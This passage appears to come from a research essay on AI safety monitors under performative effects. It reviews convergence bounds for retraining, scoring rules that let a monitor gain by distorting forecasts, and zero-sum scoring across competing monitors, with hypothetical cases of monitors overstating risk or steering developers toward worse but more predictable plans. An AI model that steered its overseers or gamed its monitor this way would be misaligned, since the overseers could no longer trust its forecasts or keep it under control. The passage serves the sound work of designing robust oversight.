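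Following is easier, and when one side's gain is exactly the other's loss, it is never worse than leading. But all these results assume that the classifier is trained on correct labels and that gaming changes a case's features without changing its label. If reviewers miss some kinds of harm, a monitor that retrains every night learns their mistakes each time and can end up as the blind monitor described earlier. The results also compare prediction losses rather than harm.

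### Performative reinforcement learning

Agents act in sequences, which the theorems for classifiers do not cover. *Performative Reinforcement Learning* (Mandal, Triantafyllou and Radanovic, 2023) extends the theory to sequences, but its learner is the agent's policy rather than a monitor. The policy might control a recommender system or a self-driving car, and the environment reacts to it. A policy is stable if it is still the best one for the environment that results from deploying it.

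To apply this to monitoring, one can swap the roles, so that the monitor is the learner, with "allow" and "block" as its actions, and the agent is part of the environment. One can also keep the agent as the learner and treat its monitor as the part of the environment that reacts. The theorem then concerns whether the agent's policy settles, rather than whether the monitor is accurate.

Mandal and colleagues describe a policy by its *occupancy measure*, which records how often it takes each action in each state, with later steps counting for less. In each round, the learner maximises its reward minus a penalty on the squares of these numbers. Convergence requires the weight of the penalty to exceed

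12 × S^1.5 × (2ε_r + 5S × ε_p)/(1 − γ)⁴

Here S is the number of states and γ is the discount factor. The sensitivities ε_r and ε_p limit how much the rewards and the transition probabilities change per unit of change in the occupancy measure.

Consider a tiny problem with 100 states and a discount of 0.9. S^1.5 is 1,000 and (1 − γ)⁴ is 0.0001, so the weight has to exceed

1.2 × 10⁸ × (2ε_r + 500ε_p)

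If both sensitivities are only 0.001, the minimum weight is about 60 million. With rewards between 0 and 1, the discounted total reward is at most 10, while with four actions per state, the penalty at this weight would be at least 7.5 million for every policy. The learner would therefore spread its actions as evenly as the environment allowed and practically ignore the reward. For a weight of 1 to be enough, both sensitivities would have to be below about 2 × 10⁻¹¹. A language-model agent has vastly more states than the 100 in this example.

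The condition is sufficient for retraining to work, but not necessary. In the experiments, one agent steered through a grid towards a goal while a group of others could override its moves by majority vote, which slightly reduced their own reward. This resembles human oversight, except that each overseer had a slightly different map of the dangers. The overseers chose between actions with a softmax, which favours the better action more strongly as its sharpness increases. With a penalty weight of 1, retraining did not settle when the sharpness was 200. With a sharpness of 10, it settled once the weight was large enough. Sharpnesses of 200 and 10 correspond to κ = 0.005 and κ = 0.1 in the KL formula, so the results are consistent with the derivation above, in which sharper reactions make retraining less stable.

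Later work has relaxed other assumptions but not this one. *Performative Reinforcement Learning in Gradually Shifting Environments* (Rank, Triantafyllou and colleagues, 2024) adds memory, so the environment depends on its previous state as well as on the policy. For ordinary retraining, the required weight grows as S^2.5/((1 − ε)(1 − γ)⁴), where ε is now how strongly the environment depends on its past. Increasing ε from 0 to 0.9 multiplies the weight by ten. The paper also proposes a method that waits between retraining runs and combines samples from several deployments, taking more from recent ones. In simulations, this method converged significantly faster than the alternatives and found better solutions.

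*Achieve Performatively Optimal Policy for Performative Reinforcement Learning* (Chen and Huang, 2025) describes how other researchers have extended the theory to larger problems with a linear structure, contaminated data and several competing agents. Those researchers all looked for stable policies, which can be worse than optimal ones. Chen and Huang give the first method that provably reaches an optimal policy in a reasonable number of steps.

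The proof requires the regularisation to outweigh the environment's reaction, and every state to have at least a probability D of occurring under any policy. With 100 states, D cannot exceed 0.01. If D is 0.01, the discount is 0.9 and each state has four actions, the sensitivity of the transitions must be below about 7 × 10⁻¹⁰. Stronger regularisation cannot compensate for a higher sensitivity, because one of the error terms grows with the regularisation. The requirement on D also conflicts with the purpose of a safety gate, which is to keep the agent out of some states altogether.

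### Monitors that gain by changing outcomes

So far we have treated only the policy as a capable agent, but many monitors are language models too. A *proper scoring rule*, such as squared error or log loss, gives a forecaster the best expected score for reporting its true beliefs, but only if the forecast does not affect the outcome. In the biased-coin example, where the forecast does affect the outcome, the monitor with the lowest loss overstated the risk.

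Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023), in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, prove that this is the normal case. If one draws the forecast's effect on outcomes at random from a broad class of smooth functions, the highest-scoring forecast is almost never accurate, unless it assigns some outcome a probability of 0 or 1. For squared error and two outcomes, the size of the error has a simple limit:

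|predicted − actual| ≤ influence × |predicted − ½|

where the influence is the most that the actual probability can change per unit of change in the prediction. In the coin example, the influence is 0.2 and the prediction is 0.333 above ½, so the limit is 0.067, which is exactly the error that occurred. With an influence of 0.5, the error can reach 25 percentage points. The researchers also simulated 948 randomly chosen effects with five possible outcomes. The average distance between the best-scoring forecast and the actual probabilities was 0.10.

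For two outcomes, such as harm and no harm, a scoring rule can be designed to keep the error arbitrarily small, provided the prediction's influence on the outcome is limited. But the rule makes accuracy matter far more at some probabilities than at others. With an influence of 0.5 and a tolerated error of 0.01 on the paper's scale, a small mistake near a probability of ⅔ matters about 360 times as much as the same mistake near ½. Halving the tolerated error raises this to about 130,000. Provably, every rule with this guarantee has a similar imbalance, and no rule can give the guarantee for three or more outcomes. A gate does not meet the condition on influence, because the outcome changes abruptly at the threshold.

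A better solution is to hold the outcomes fixed while fitting the forecast. Oesterheld and colleagues show that a performatively stable forecast is accurate by definition, and that repeated retraining and no-regret learning lead to accurate forecasts under suitable conditions. Ordinary training on logged data holds the outcomes fixed, because the update doesn't include the effect a score would have had on them.

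A monitor trained like this could still come to influence outcomes. *Joint Scoring Rules* (Hudson, 2024) lists several routes, including selection among many models and a model that searches for the prediction with the best expected score. Selection could happen by accident, because a developer who runs several monitors on live traffic and keeps the most accurate one is selecting partly for monitors that make their own traffic predictable.

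Accuracy also isn't enough when several forecasts would each come true. Oesterheld and colleagues give the example of a newspaper's AI that predicts the chance of a bank run, where a forecast of 10%, 60% or 90% would be accurate once readers reacted to it. A forecaster that maximises its score has reason to prefer 10% or 90%, the more certain forecasts, regardless of which is better for the bank.

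Hudson considers forecasts that people use to choose between actions. Suppose a developer wants a task to succeed, and plan A has a 50% chance of success while plan B has a 25% chance. Under the log score, an accurate monitor leads the developer to choose A, and its expected score is −0.69. If the monitor instead puts A's chance at 20%, the developer chooses the worse plan, B, whose result is easier to predict, and the monitor's expected score rises to −0.56.

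The proposed remedy is to use at least two monitors and give each one

its own score − the average score of the others

If the developer chooses a more predictable plan, every monitor's score rises equally, so none benefits relative to the others. Suppose two monitors both put plan A at 20%, and the developer acts on the most favourable forecast for each plan. Each monitor's net score, which is its own score minus the other's, is zero. If one monitor switches to the true figure of 50%, the developer chooses A. That monitor then scores −0.69 and the other −0.92, which raises the accurate monitor's net score to about 0.22.

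Hudson proves that with this decision rule, every equilibrium leads to the best action and an accurate forecast for it. Among scoring rules that treat all outcomes alike, only zero-sum ones can achieve this. In a toy experiment with eight actions and eight outcomes, a monitor trained under an ordinary score became more accurate about the actions people chose but less accurate overall. The benefit to its user soon stopped growing. Under zero-sum training, both kinds of accuracy improved and the user's benefit kept rising. Zero-sum training also reduced steering in monitors that had already learned to steer.

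The theory assumes that all the monitors have the same information. It also gives them only a weak incentive to forecast accurately for actions that nobody takes, which is a serious gap for a gate because every blocked command is such an action. Choosing actions at random some of the time would strengthen the incentive. Hudson shows that the developer can exclude unacceptable actions from the random choice, but forecasts for those actions then remain untested. The forecasts also have to cover each action in enough detail, because if "allow" includes many ways the agent might continue, a forecast can still influence which one happens. Finally, the scores depend on recorded outcomes, so monitors that compete to predict the reviewers' labels will reproduce any errors in those labels.

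### Assumption by assumption

| Result | Main assumptions | Do they hold for a capable agent? | What remains if they do not |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retraining converges to one stable monitor | Smooth, weak reaction; strongly convex loss | Plausible for a small probe and a policy with a strong KL penalty; unlikely for a gate, a hard-trained policy or a neural-network monitor | Raising κ, lowering λ and changing the monitor in small steps still reduce swings |
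| Retraining recovers the stable signal | Linear reaction; constant s and b; every kind of case keeps appearing | Unlikely while the policy is training; a gate breaks the last assumption | Useful between policy updates if audits supply labels for blocked actions |
| Retraining converges despite memory | New data depend only on the old data and the current monitor, and only weakly | Unlikely if the agent keeps notes or context that its behaviour does not reveal | Gradual adaptation can still damp oscillations |
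| No-regret learning gives a stable mixture or sequence | Convex loss; observed outcomes; no limit on the reaction | Any reaction is allowed, but neural networks break convexity and gates hide outcomes | A comparison with fixed monitors on past data, with no promise about harm or the next round |
| Update speeds decide who leads | Large difference in speed; correct labels that gaming cannot change | The difference in speed is common; correct labels are much less certain | A reason to compare the retraining schedules of the monitor and the agent |
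| Performative reinforcement learning converges | Few states; enormous regularisation or almost no reaction | No | Evidence from small simulations that smoother reactions and more regularisation help |
| Special scoring rules keep an influential monitor accurate | Two outcomes; limited influence | Sometimes for alarms; not for gates | Fit monitors to fixed outcomes, and do not select them by live accuracy alone |
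| Zero-sum scoring removes the gain from steering choices | Shared information; reliable outcomes; detailed actions | Only in part, because blocked actions have no outcomes | Toy evidence that competition between monitors reduces steering |
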